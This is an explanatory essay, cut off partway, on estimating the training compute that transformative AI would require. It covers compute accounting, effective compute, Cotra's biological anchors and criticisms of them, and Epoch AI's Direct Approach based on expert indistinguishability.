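# How much training compute transformative AI needs, and how the training method changes the estimate

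## What is being estimated: training compute, effective compute and transformative AI

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic computers do to turn an AI model with random settings into a working one. Over the past decade, developers have fairly regularly found that using more arithmetic and more data produces more capable models. Some forecasters therefore use training compute to predict the future of AI. They estimate how much a developer would need to train an AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and then what year someone will be able to afford it.

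Central estimates of the training compute needed for transformative AI run from about 10^29 arithmetic operations to beyond 10^35, a millionfold range. Much of that range reflects real disagreement, above all about how the AI would learn. Some of it arises because forecasters define transformative AI differently or measure compute relative to the algorithms of different years. Two forecasters who agree on what a given system would need can therefore still publish numbers a hundredfold apart.

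### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* defines a floating-point operation as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and decimals. FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or data centre, not the size of a training run.

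For a language model the total depends mainly on two quantities. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. A rule of thumb connects them:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. To learn from the error, it then works backwards through the network and calculates how the error depends on each parameter and on each intermediate value. This takes about four operations per parameter, twice as many as the prediction.

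GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and saw about 300 billion tokens in training:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

The same calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, gives 3.8 × 10^25, which matches the figure listed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI training runs. The rule is rough because it leaves out some of the computation that relates distant tokens to each other, which grows with the length of the text. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, only the active parameters count.

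### The runs so far

The New York Times published estimates for several OpenAI models in October 2026, and Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives them in Italian. The table also includes GPT-3, using the sum above, and two models from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI gives the total for Grok-3 in its list of large models and the total for Grok 4 in a summary of its findings.

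| Model | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 |

From GPT-4 onwards, these figures are all outsiders' estimates, because the large developers no longer publish the details needed to calculate them. Artificial Analysis notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how many parameters GPT-6 Astra has. But PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who called the model's training run the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic).

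Total training compute can also be calculated from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the speed each one sustains and the length of the run. If each of 100,000 chips sustained an assumed round figure of 10^15 operations per second, the cluster would perform 10^20 operations per second and reach 10^27 in 10^7 seconds, just under four months. The published estimate is therefore at least plausible, though a two-month run would give only about half that total.

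When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even for GPT-2, published figures differ by about that much, with Construction Physics giving 2.3 × 10^21. Errors of this size would matter to a regulator enforcing a legal threshold, but they matter much less here because estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI are uncertain by factors of thousands.

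All these totals cover only the final training run. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5's whole development, including experiments, probably used more. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research rather than to final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An estimate of 10^32 FLOP for some future AI also covers only one run, so a laboratory with only that much compute would have none left for the experiments needed to work out how to do the run.

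### Imitation training and reinforcement learning

Imitation training means training a model to predict or reproduce what people wrote or did. A language model receives part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token the author wrote more likely. Developers call this long first phase pre-training, and the 6 in the rule applies to this phase.

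In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, each attempt gets a score from a test or a judge, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, learned this way by playing against itself, without copying human games. Developers train current language models first by imitation and then by RL, for instance on programming and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

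An estimate of the FLOP required always assumes a particular training method. Training a model until its scientific papers are indistinguishable from a scientist's may take a different amount of compute than training it to be good at science.

### Effective compute and the reference year

As algorithms and training data improve, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Forecasters account for this by using effective compute. In a report on how quickly AI might go from useful to transformative, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy defines it as software quality multiplied by physical compute. In its example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

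Suppose, to have a number to work with, that software became a hundred times more efficient between 2023 and 2026. Then:

10^27 physical FLOP in 2026 × 100 = 10^29 effective FLOP, in 2023 terms

10^32 FLOP needed with 2023 algorithms ÷ 100 = 10^30 FLOP needed with 2026 algorithms

The gap between the compute a developer has and the compute it needs is a factor of a thousand on either line. Dividing 10^32 by 10^27 gives a factor of a hundred thousand, but this overstates the gap because the two figures are for different years.

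This is why a compute requirement is almost meaningless without a reference year. Open Philanthropy's report takes 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms as its median for AI that can do all cognitive work, while Epoch AI's 2023 essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* centres on 10^32 with 2023 algorithms. The two estimates differ by four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If software improved a hundredfold between 2020 and 2023, the different reference years account for two of those four.

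"With 2020 algorithms" also needs explaining, since nobody in 2020 knew how to do a training run a trillion times larger than any before it. The Open Philanthropy report means that experts in 2020, if given the compute, could have designed a successful run after about two to five years of experiments. Using a single multiplier for software progress is also a simplification. Epoch AI's newsletter guesses that software gains are around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, but notes that some improvements save a larger share of the compute in larger runs. The conversion rate between 2020 FLOP and 2026 FLOP therefore depends on the size of the run.

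### Where the finish line stands

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that, if widely deployed, would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The definition concerns effects and leaves open what the system is like inside, or whether it is one system at all. Epoch AI's essay turns it into a test with a date. TAI arrives in the first year after 2022 in which any of three things happens:

- gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak
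- world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak
- fewer than one billion humans remain alive

The energy condition covers the possibility that economic statistics miss the change, and the last condition covers the possibility that AI transforms the world through a disaster. The compute requirement is the size of the largest training run in the year before transformative AI arrives, provided that nobody has acted to delay it.

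Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability. It usually means software that can do whatever a human can, which leaves it unclear whether the human is the median person, someone in the top tenth or the best in each field. The Open Philanthropy report defines AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, where "readily" means that an organisation could adapt its work to the AI profitably and within a year.

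Full automation requires even more, because enough copies must run to replace everyone who now does the work. Epoch AI's essay estimated that all the world's AI hardware in 2023 could perform at most about 10^22 operations per second. If each human-equivalent worker needs 10^15 operations per second (a common estimate for the brain), perfect AGI software released that year could have filled about 10 million jobs, compared with a human labour force of around 3 billion. Automating the whole economy, rather than just its cognitive work, would also require machines for physical work.

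Transformative AI and AGI could therefore arrive at different times, in either order. A collection of narrow systems might transform the economy before any system qualifies as AGI. The same essay notes that nearly 40% of jobs in the United States can be done entirely remotely, and predicts that automating purely intellectual tasks would by itself multiply growth. AGI might also exist for a while in too few copies to transform much.

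Setting a lower threshold for transformative AI reduces the compute estimate. The Open Philanthropy report guesses that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. If, as a simplification, the share of tasks rises evenly between those points, each factor of ten in compute adds 20 percentage points. Requiring 80% of tasks instead of 100% then lowers the estimate by one order of magnitude. Requiring only 50%, where the report suspects that AI may already be having roughly transformative effects, lowers it by two and a half.

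The guess of four is uncertain, however. The report considers anything from one to eight plausible, and across that range, going from 100% down to 80% reduces the estimate by a factor of between two and a hundred. It would be a mistake to read much into a tenfold difference between two published estimates without first checking what counts as success in each.

### From a requirement to a date

Nobody can work out the requirement to within a factor of two, and the uncertainties multiply. A forecaster who is unsure of the necessary model size by a factor of 100 and of the necessary data by another 100 may be wrong about their product by 10,000. The natural thing to put a probability distribution on is therefore the exponent. Epoch AI's essay gives a centre of 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If the curve is bell-shaped, that means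 roughly a two-thirds chance that the true figure lies between 10^29 and 10^35. (Averaging the FLOP themselves would be no use. With a spread this wide the average comes out above 10^42, because a few very unlikely and very large values swamp everything else.)

To turn this distribution of compute requirements into dates, a forecaster also needs a separate estimate of the effective compute that the largest training run will have in each future year. That compute is the product of the developer's spending, the number of operations per dollar and the efficiency of the software. If compute is all that matters, the probability of TAI by a given year is the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the compute available by then.

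With the assumed hundredfold gain in software, GPT-6 Astra's training run comes to 10^29 effective FLOP. This is one standard deviation below the centre of Epoch AI's curve, which gives a 16% probability that transformative AI needs no more than that. The probability reaches 50% at 10^32, and how long the largest run takes to reach that level depends on how fast effective compute grows. Epoch AI reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues and software improves at the assumed pace, the thousandfold gap would close in a little over two years. The Open Philanthropy report projects that growth in effective compute will slow to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year once developers can no longer claim a larger share of the world's AI chips, leaving aside any help from AI in research. At that rate, closing the gap would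 take seven and a half years.

The faster trend seems to have weakened already. Grok-3, which Epoch AI dates to February 2025, was the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would have reached almost thirteen times Grok-3's total by September 2026, when OpenAI began to release Astra, but Astra's estimated total is only about twice Grok-3's.

Two forecasts can use the same distribution of compute requirements and still give different dates for AGI. Open Philanthropy's report used the same distribution as Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. But it assumed higher maximum spending on the largest training run and that AI would speed up AI research along the way, and it allowed for large amounts of compute when the AI is run. Its median year for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors.

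If a run of 10^29 effective FLOP has taken place and no industrial revolution has followed, some of the 16% probability below that point must be removed. Removing all of it would raise the median requirement to about 10^32.6, four times higher. That is probably too large a correction, since firms need time to put a new technology to work, so the effect of a model that is already capable enough would not appear in the growth figures immediately.

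## Estimates from the human brain and from evolution

Evolution and childhood are the only processes known to have produced human intelligence. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Bio Anchors), Cotra (2020) therefore estimates how much computation each of them used and how much a developer with 2020 algorithms would need by comparison. She also uses the adult brain as a guide to how large an AI model would have to be. Her six estimates, which she calls anchors, have medians from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP.

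Cotra assigns 65% of her probability to three anchors that share one method. She starts from the brain's computing speed, derives the size of the model, and then estimates the training data it needs from how data needs have grown with model size in real AI systems. The result depends most on how often the model gets feedback on its performance, which biology doesn't determine.

### From a brain to a model

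Nerve cells signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed the neuroscience in a 2020 report, and one of his methods counts the brain's computation spike by spike. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like algorithms, goes through it in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023):

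10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second

Daniel Dewey takes the same range from Carlsmith in *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021). Cotra's central estimate, 10^15, is in the middle of that range.

Cotra then assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times as much computation as the brain, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person gets in one second, such as reading about three tokens of text, however fast the computer processes it.

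The number of parameters follows from the speed. In ordinary neural networks each parameter takes part in roughly 1 to 100 operations every time the model processes an input. Cotra expects a model running at human speed to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, a range that covers the firing rate of synapses, the pace of speech (about 2.5 words a second) and human reaction times (about a quarter of a second). Each parameter would then account for anything from 0.1 to 1,000 operations a second. She settles on about 30:

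10^16 ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10^14 parameters

That is about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3 and close to the number of synapses in a human brain.

### Data and the effective horizon

Larger models need more training data. Researchers describe this relationship with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. In Cotra's version, the number of learning signals a model needs grows with its parameters raised to a power of about 0.8, so a tenfold larger model needs about six times as many:

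training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the FLOP per subjective second, P is the number of parameters, and K is a constant of about 1,700. H is the effective horizon length, the average amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project says it knows of no discussion of such horizons earlier than Cotra's.

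With her central values, the model needs about two learning signals per parameter:

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14 signals

If each signal takes one subjective second, training requires 10^16 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. If each takes a subjective year (about 32 million seconds), training requires 2 × 10^38 FLOP. The model size and the number of signals are the same in both cases, but in the second the model has to run for a year to get each signal.

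Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from a second to several years plausible. She therefore splits this span into three ranges: 1 second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks, and 1.7 weeks to 32 years. (The report prints 8.8 hours as the start of the longest range, but that doesn't fit the width and median it gives.) Their typical horizons are about 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year, and their median training requirements are 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38 FLOP, respectively.

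Multiplying the central values gives 2 × 10^32, 2 × 10^35 and 2 × 10^38, somewhat more than Cotra's medians. Her medians come from a simulation that draws each input from a distribution, and when those distributions are lopsided, the median of the product differs from the product of the medians. The typical horizon still accounts for six of the seven orders of magnitude between 10^31 and 10^38, because it grows a millionfold from the short range to the long one.

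### How the training method sets the horizon

The horizon depends partly on the task and partly on how the developer trains the model to do it. For example, if a system that answers customer service calls learns only from whether the customer was satisfied at the end, its horizon is the length of a call, perhaps a few minutes. Cotra describes a method that needs less compute. The developer trains the model on internet text, then trains it to predict what the human representative said in transcripts of real calls, and finally uses RL to improve its ratings. The first two stages give the model a signal for every token, so it can learn most of what it needs, including grammatical English, at a horizon of about a second.

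Developers face the same choice with harder work, such as proving a theorem or writing a novel. They could let a model work for several subjective years and then have a person judge the result, or they could train it to imitate a human expert one short step at a time. According to the formula, each signal from a record of the expert's steps takes tens of millions of times less compute than a judgment of the finished work. But the formula does not estimate whether a model that copies the steps will learn to do the work, or how many more signals it might need to copy them well enough.

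Besides using imitation, developers can shorten the horizon by having human overseers reward actions that they expect to help later, much as parents praise a child for doing homework. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to reach a better decision, and then train the model to produce that decision directly, which is roughly how AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Some tasks also need less foresight than their length suggests. Games of Dota 2 last about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program played strongly with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for its mediocre strategy.

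Cotra takes long horizons seriously because a model that replaces human workers would have to learn new skills about as quickly as people do. Standard training is much less efficient. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, played for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while human professionals train for a few years. Cotra suspects that developers will have to train models specifically to learn well, which researchers call meta-learning. To find out which of two models learns a profession faster, a developer might have to watch both for months. Evolution probably involved a similar delay, since it selected animals partly for their ability to learn and their generations lasted months or years.

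She works through a small example, a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second:

3,600 × 10^11 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so it was no surprise to Cotra that nobody had done it.

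A real training run would mix short and long horizons, and H is their average. If 99% of the signals take a second and 1% take a year, the average is 3.7 days, which puts the run in the medium range. A small share of long-horizon signals can therefore account for most of the training compute.

Cotra also tries a model in which longer lessons are steadily rarer. It has ten timescales, each ten times longer than the last, from one second to a billion seconds. A fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if q is 0.2. Nobody has measured q, and Cotra found that different intuitions about the mixture explained much of the disagreement among the people she talked to.

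Dewey's estimate, which draws heavily on Cotra's, shows the same sensitivity. He estimates that a model would need between 10^12 and 10^26 data points to match anything a brain can do in one second. The range reflects his uncertainty about the size of the brain and about whether feedback is frequent and rich, as in predicting text, or rare and poor, as in very long RL episodes.

### A lifetime, a genome and half a billion years

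For the lifetime anchor, Cotra skips model size and horizons and counts the computation in a brain from birth to about age 32:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

GPT-3.5 passed this figure in 2022, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is nearly a thousand times larger, so using as much computation as a growing brain is not enough by itself for transformative AI. Cotra expected this in 2020 and raised the median a thousandfold, to 10^27, partly because AI models need far more data than children do and partly because children are born with a head start, such as an intuitive grasp of faces and physics. She also cites an informal comparison in which human-made things cost about 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts.

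She then adjusted all the anchors because nobody had built transformative AI yet. She ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and moved the lifetime median to about 10^28.

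The genome anchor assumes a model that uses about as much computation as a brain but has far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, and evolution searched through genomes of this size rather than through every possible way of wiring a brain. A developer who could do the same would have to learn only about one parameter per byte of the genome. Cotra keeps the long horizon, which averages about five years, and gets a median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

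She doubts that researchers could soon design such a compact architecture. She finds the anchor more plausible as a guess at how many long lessons an ordinary network needs, but the video game example counts against that too. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so at one hour-long lesson per byte, a fast learner of video games would have cost less than $3 million to train in 2020, but researchers had tried and failed to build one.

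For the evolution anchor Cotra adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, roughly 600 million years ago. Tiny worms called nematodes contribute as much to the total as animals with large brains, because there are so many of them:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The table lists all six anchors with the probability Cotra gives each. All the medians are for 2020 algorithms.

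| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Horizon | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain up to age 32, raised a thousandfold | not used | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Model size | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, genome's size | 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Model size | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
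| Neural network, long horizon | Model size | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains | not used | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even evolution's total would not be enough.

Suppose software improved as in the earlier examples, a hundredfold between 2020 and 2023 and another hundredfold by 2026. Astra's 10^27 physical FLOP would then be equivalent to about 10^31 FLOP with 2020 software, which is the median of the short-horizon anchor. Someone who believed only in that anchor should therefore have given a run of Astra's size about an even chance of being enough to train transformative AI.

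### If an AI could learn as a brain does

Cotra gives the lifetime anchor only 5% weight, but Byrnes thinks the brain's efficiency is a realistic target. He first estimates the compute needed to run a brain-like AI. Within Carlsmith's range, he prefers 10^13 to 10^14 spikes through synapses per second and about one FLOP per spike. He thinks 10^14 FLOP per second is more than enough for human-level AI.

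One reason is that reproducing what a machine achieves takes much less compute than simulating its parts. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can take far longer by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. Byrnes's other example is the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. An exact imitation of the console had trouble running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, while good-enough imitations had run on 25-megahertz machines in the 1990s. By analogy, he would reduce the compute figure for simulating neurons by a large factor, perhaps 100, though he says he offers no justification for this number.

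Then there is the cost of training. In Cotra's short-horizon case, a model that uses 10^16 FLOP per subjective second trains on 10^31 FLOP in total, which amounts to 10^15 seconds of experience, or about 30 million years. A person needs about 10^9 seconds. Byrnes puts the gap between brains and language models, in the ratio of training compute to running compute, at about seven orders of magnitude, and he has no good explanation for it. If an AI could learn as efficiently as a person and ran at his 10^14 FLOP per second, its training would take:

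10^14 × 10^9 = 10^23 FLOP

A training run of 10^23 FLOP would use less compute than GPT-3 did. A thousand of the gaming graphics cards that Byrnes uses for comparison, each performing 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, could finish it in two weeks at full speed. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) goes further and guesses that one such card could train a human-level AI from scratch. This would take 38 years at 10^23 FLOP, or about five months with his hundredfold saving.

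A reply on the Alignment Forum to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* disputes the comparison with the graphics card. The card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers, but most of the brain's synapses are inactive at any moment. A card running a brain-like network might therefore do much less useful work per second than its rated speed.

A more basic objection is that the lifetime figure leaves out all the computation in the hundreds of millions of years of selection that shaped a newborn's brain. Byrnes agrees that evolution did some fine-tuning, for instance of the brain's layout and the settings that control learning, but he thinks a small team of programmers could reproduce it by trial and error. The size of the genome gives him some support. Dewey points out that its 750 million bytes are very unlikely to hold separate settings for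 10^14 synapses, so whatever evolution supplied must be compact. But finding something compact can still take an enormous search, as guessing a password can.

Critics of the 2025 essay also doubt that the first transformative AI would need so little compute, even if an algorithm like the brain's exists. Early versions would probably be much less efficient than the brain. If they needed a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime, the total would be 10^27 FLOP, Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor before she discounted the low values. Developers could also combine the new algorithm with imitation of human text and get useful results from a large training run well before anyone had perfected the algorithm.

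Byrnes expects imitation to help much less than this. He distinguishes predicting people from copying them. Someone who hears a colleague say something absurd can learn to expect him to repeat it without starting to say it herself. A language model in pre-training learns to produce whatever the text contains, and Byrnes thinks that building this tendency into a brain-like learner would hinder its understanding.

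Nobody has built such a learner, so the dispute remains open. Byrnes's 10^23 figure is not directly comparable to Cotra's medians, because her medians are for 2020 algorithms and his figure applies to whatever year someone discovers the right algorithm. In Cotra's framework, that discovery would count as an enormous jump in algorithmic progress.

### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach, arguing that the amount of computation evolution or a brain used doesn't determine how much a very different process would need to get the same result. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains that Yudkowsky also expected a change of method too fundamental for Cotra's measure of algorithmic progress to capture. Similarly, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but people could by 1920, and that took more than gradual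 improvement in efficiency.

Chess shows that a biological comparison can greatly overestimate the size of the model a task needs. Byrnes estimates that a program can play at a superhuman level with fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses and a person has at least 10^14. An estimate anchored to the human brain, whose full power people once thought chess required, would have been millions of times too large. Science may make better use of the brain than chess does, but the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Byrnes quotes, said in 2018 that it wasn't clear how much better.

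Yudkowsky's objection applies in full to the lifetime and evolution anchors, which take their totals directly from biology. In the neural-network anchors, only the size of the model comes from the brain. But a smaller model also needs less data, so training compute falls faster than model size. If a model ten times smaller than Cotra assumed were enough, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 10^1.8, or about 63.

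The same multiplier makes the adjustment for inefficient software important. In a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph noted that Cotra based this adjustment on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip with that of the brain. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the learning algorithms of 2020 and would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Yet Cotra treats the result as the requirement with 2020 algorithms and reduces it for each later year of progress. If the figure isn't specific to 2020, it isn't clear when the reductions should start.

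This is a serious problem for any date the model produces. Schneider-Joseph puts the adjustment at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, while Cotra's calculation of model size uses only one. Using the larger figure would raise the neural-network medians by another 2.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 500. The data side of the calculation is better supported, since Cotra based it partly on how AI systems of the time actually scaled.

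Alexander criticizes the anchors less. He now thinks the report's central date of about 2050 is far too late, but he blames this mainly on its low estimate of algorithmic progress. He thinks the high and low anchors roughly cancelled out, and reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast. He writes that the averaging may have worked as intended, or Cotra may have been lucky.

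The cancellation is a weak test, however. Cotra puts 35% of the probability on anchors below the medium-horizon one and 35% on anchors or unknown requirements above it. Because these weights are balanced, the median stays near the medium-horizon anchor almost regardless of where the others are. If evolution's total were a million times larger, the median would hardly move. Also, no one has yet trained a system that shows what the true requirement is.

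Alexander draws some evidence about horizons from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take people. By early 2026 the best models could do most tasks that take seconds and many that take hours. Since they still weren't AGI, Alexander concludes that the anchor based on seconds is wrong. He also doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, because people can split most projects into shorter pieces.

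METR's horizon is the length of the tasks a trained model can do, while Cotra's effective horizon is the amount of experience the model needs during training for each useful signal. A model that was trained mostly to predict the next token, a horizon of about a second, and can complete tasks lasting hours is evidence that short-horizon training is less limited than Cotra feared. That makes the anchors that require less compute more plausible. The evidence is weaker if much of the ability came from RL on longer tasks, which the developers added after pre-training.

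Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Bio Anchors but still finds it useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treats the method as a way to set limits rather than to find a precise answer. Cotra's evolution anchor works best for this purpose. On her figures, AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than all the animals on Earth perform in one second, yet it learned to play StarCraft at a professional level. Evolution also had to work with noisy signals of which animals were fitter, and with far larger populations than a computer search would need. Cotra puts about 90% probability on 10^41 FLOP or less being enough to train transformative AI, even with 2020 algorithms, and about 80% on the requirement being no more than the long-horizon anchor.

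## An upper bound from copying human work until no expert can tell

The Direct Approach, a method from Epoch AI, estimates training compute from what an AI produces, without comparing it to brains or evolution. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model whose scientific writing an expert could not tell from a real scientist's, even after reading the equivalent of several papers. Such a model could presumably do the scientist's job, so they treat the figure as an upper bound on the compute that transformative AI needs.

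With the published inputs, the central estimate is about 10^35 FLOP. Correcting an error in the underlying scaling law lowers it to between 10^32 and 10^33 FLOP. Both figures are very uncertain because it is unclear how much text the expert should have to read, and a model needs roughly a million times more compute to write convincingly for ten times as long.

### Why fooling an expert might be enough

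The method assumes that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as good at the work, because any weakness would give it away. Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 relies on the same idea. But a model can match experts without being mistaken for one. A Go program, for example, can beat every human and still play in a way that people easily recognise as a machine's. Copying people is therefore one way to automate their work, and others may need less compute.

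Barnett and Besiroglu measure how well a model copies people by its k-performance. This is the average number of samples, such as tokens of text or moves in a game, a judge must see to reliably tell the model from a human expert. In their example, a chess program has a k-performance of 250 moves with a grandmaster as the judge. Almost all chess games are shorter than that, so the grandmaster would rarely identify the program within a single game. The program therefore probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

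Barnett and Besiroglu choose writing scientific papers as the task for transformative AI. On the web page that turns the method into a forecast, Epoch AI considers work indistinguishable from real science a strong candidate for something that would transform the economy. But papers report experiments, and a model trained only on text could make up plausible results without anyone having done the research. A judge who sees only the text might never notice. Barnett and Besiroglu imagine a judge with unlimited time and any tools, who could presumably try to repeat the experiment, but their calculation covers only the evidence in the text.

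### How much a single token gives away

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts human text. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the author wrote, in units called nats. If the model gave that token a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69 nats, and if it gave it a 100% chance, the loss is zero.

Even a perfect model would have some loss, because people don't always continue a sentence in the same way. Imagine a sentence that people finish with "rain" half the time and "snow" half the time. A model that knows this has an average loss of 0.693 nats, which is the entropy of the human choice. A model that gives "rain" 60% and "snow" 40% has an average loss of 0.714. The extra 0.020 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones:

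loss = entropy of human text + KL divergence

The KL divergence is also the average evidence that one token gives a judge. Suppose the judge knows both sets of probabilities and is reading text by a person, without knowing who wrote it. The word "snow" is 1.25 times as likely from a person as from the model, so it counts slightly in favour of a human author, while "rain" counts slightly against. Averaged over many such sentences, the evidence favours a human author by 0.020 nats per token.

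### How long an ideal judge must read

The judge begins with even odds and keeps reading until she is 90% sure either way, which means odds of 9 to 1. On the logarithmic scale she has to travel ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, in one direction or the other. If her confidence is justified, she stops at the right answer 90% of the time and at the wrong one 10% of the time. Her average progress towards the right answer is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76 nats. Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s that the average length of such a test is this total divided by the average evidence per step:

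tokens an ideal judge needs ≈ 1.76 ÷ KL divergence per token

For the rain-and-snow model, that is about 86 tokens. No other method of judging would reach the same level of confidence in fewer tokens on average.

The 90% threshold is a convention, but k-performance depends on it. A judge who wants to be 99% sure needs 4.5 nats of evidence, so she reads 2.6 times as much before deciding, and the same model's k-performance is 2.6 times higher.

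Wald's result is for independent samples, such as marbles drawn from a bag, but each word in a text depends on the words before it. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat language as stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistical patterns don't drift and that one long enough sample reveals all of them. Under that assumption, the average evidence per token approaches a constant as the text gets longer, and the formula still works.

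They acknowledge that real language isn't like this, since a word may depend on something arbitrarily far back. A paper's conclusions have to agree with a method described ten pages earlier and with laboratory events that the text barely mentions. If a model goes wrong mainly in these long-range connections, later pages contain more evidence per token that a model wrote them than early pages do, and an estimate based on average loss is too optimistic. Nuño Sempere, in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, accepts the assumption as a reasonable approximation but isn't sure it covers texts containing new scientific discoveries.

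### From compute to loss

To connect this test to compute, Barnett and Besiroglu use a scaling law from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. They trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the final losses. It is known as the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model they then built to test their conclusions:

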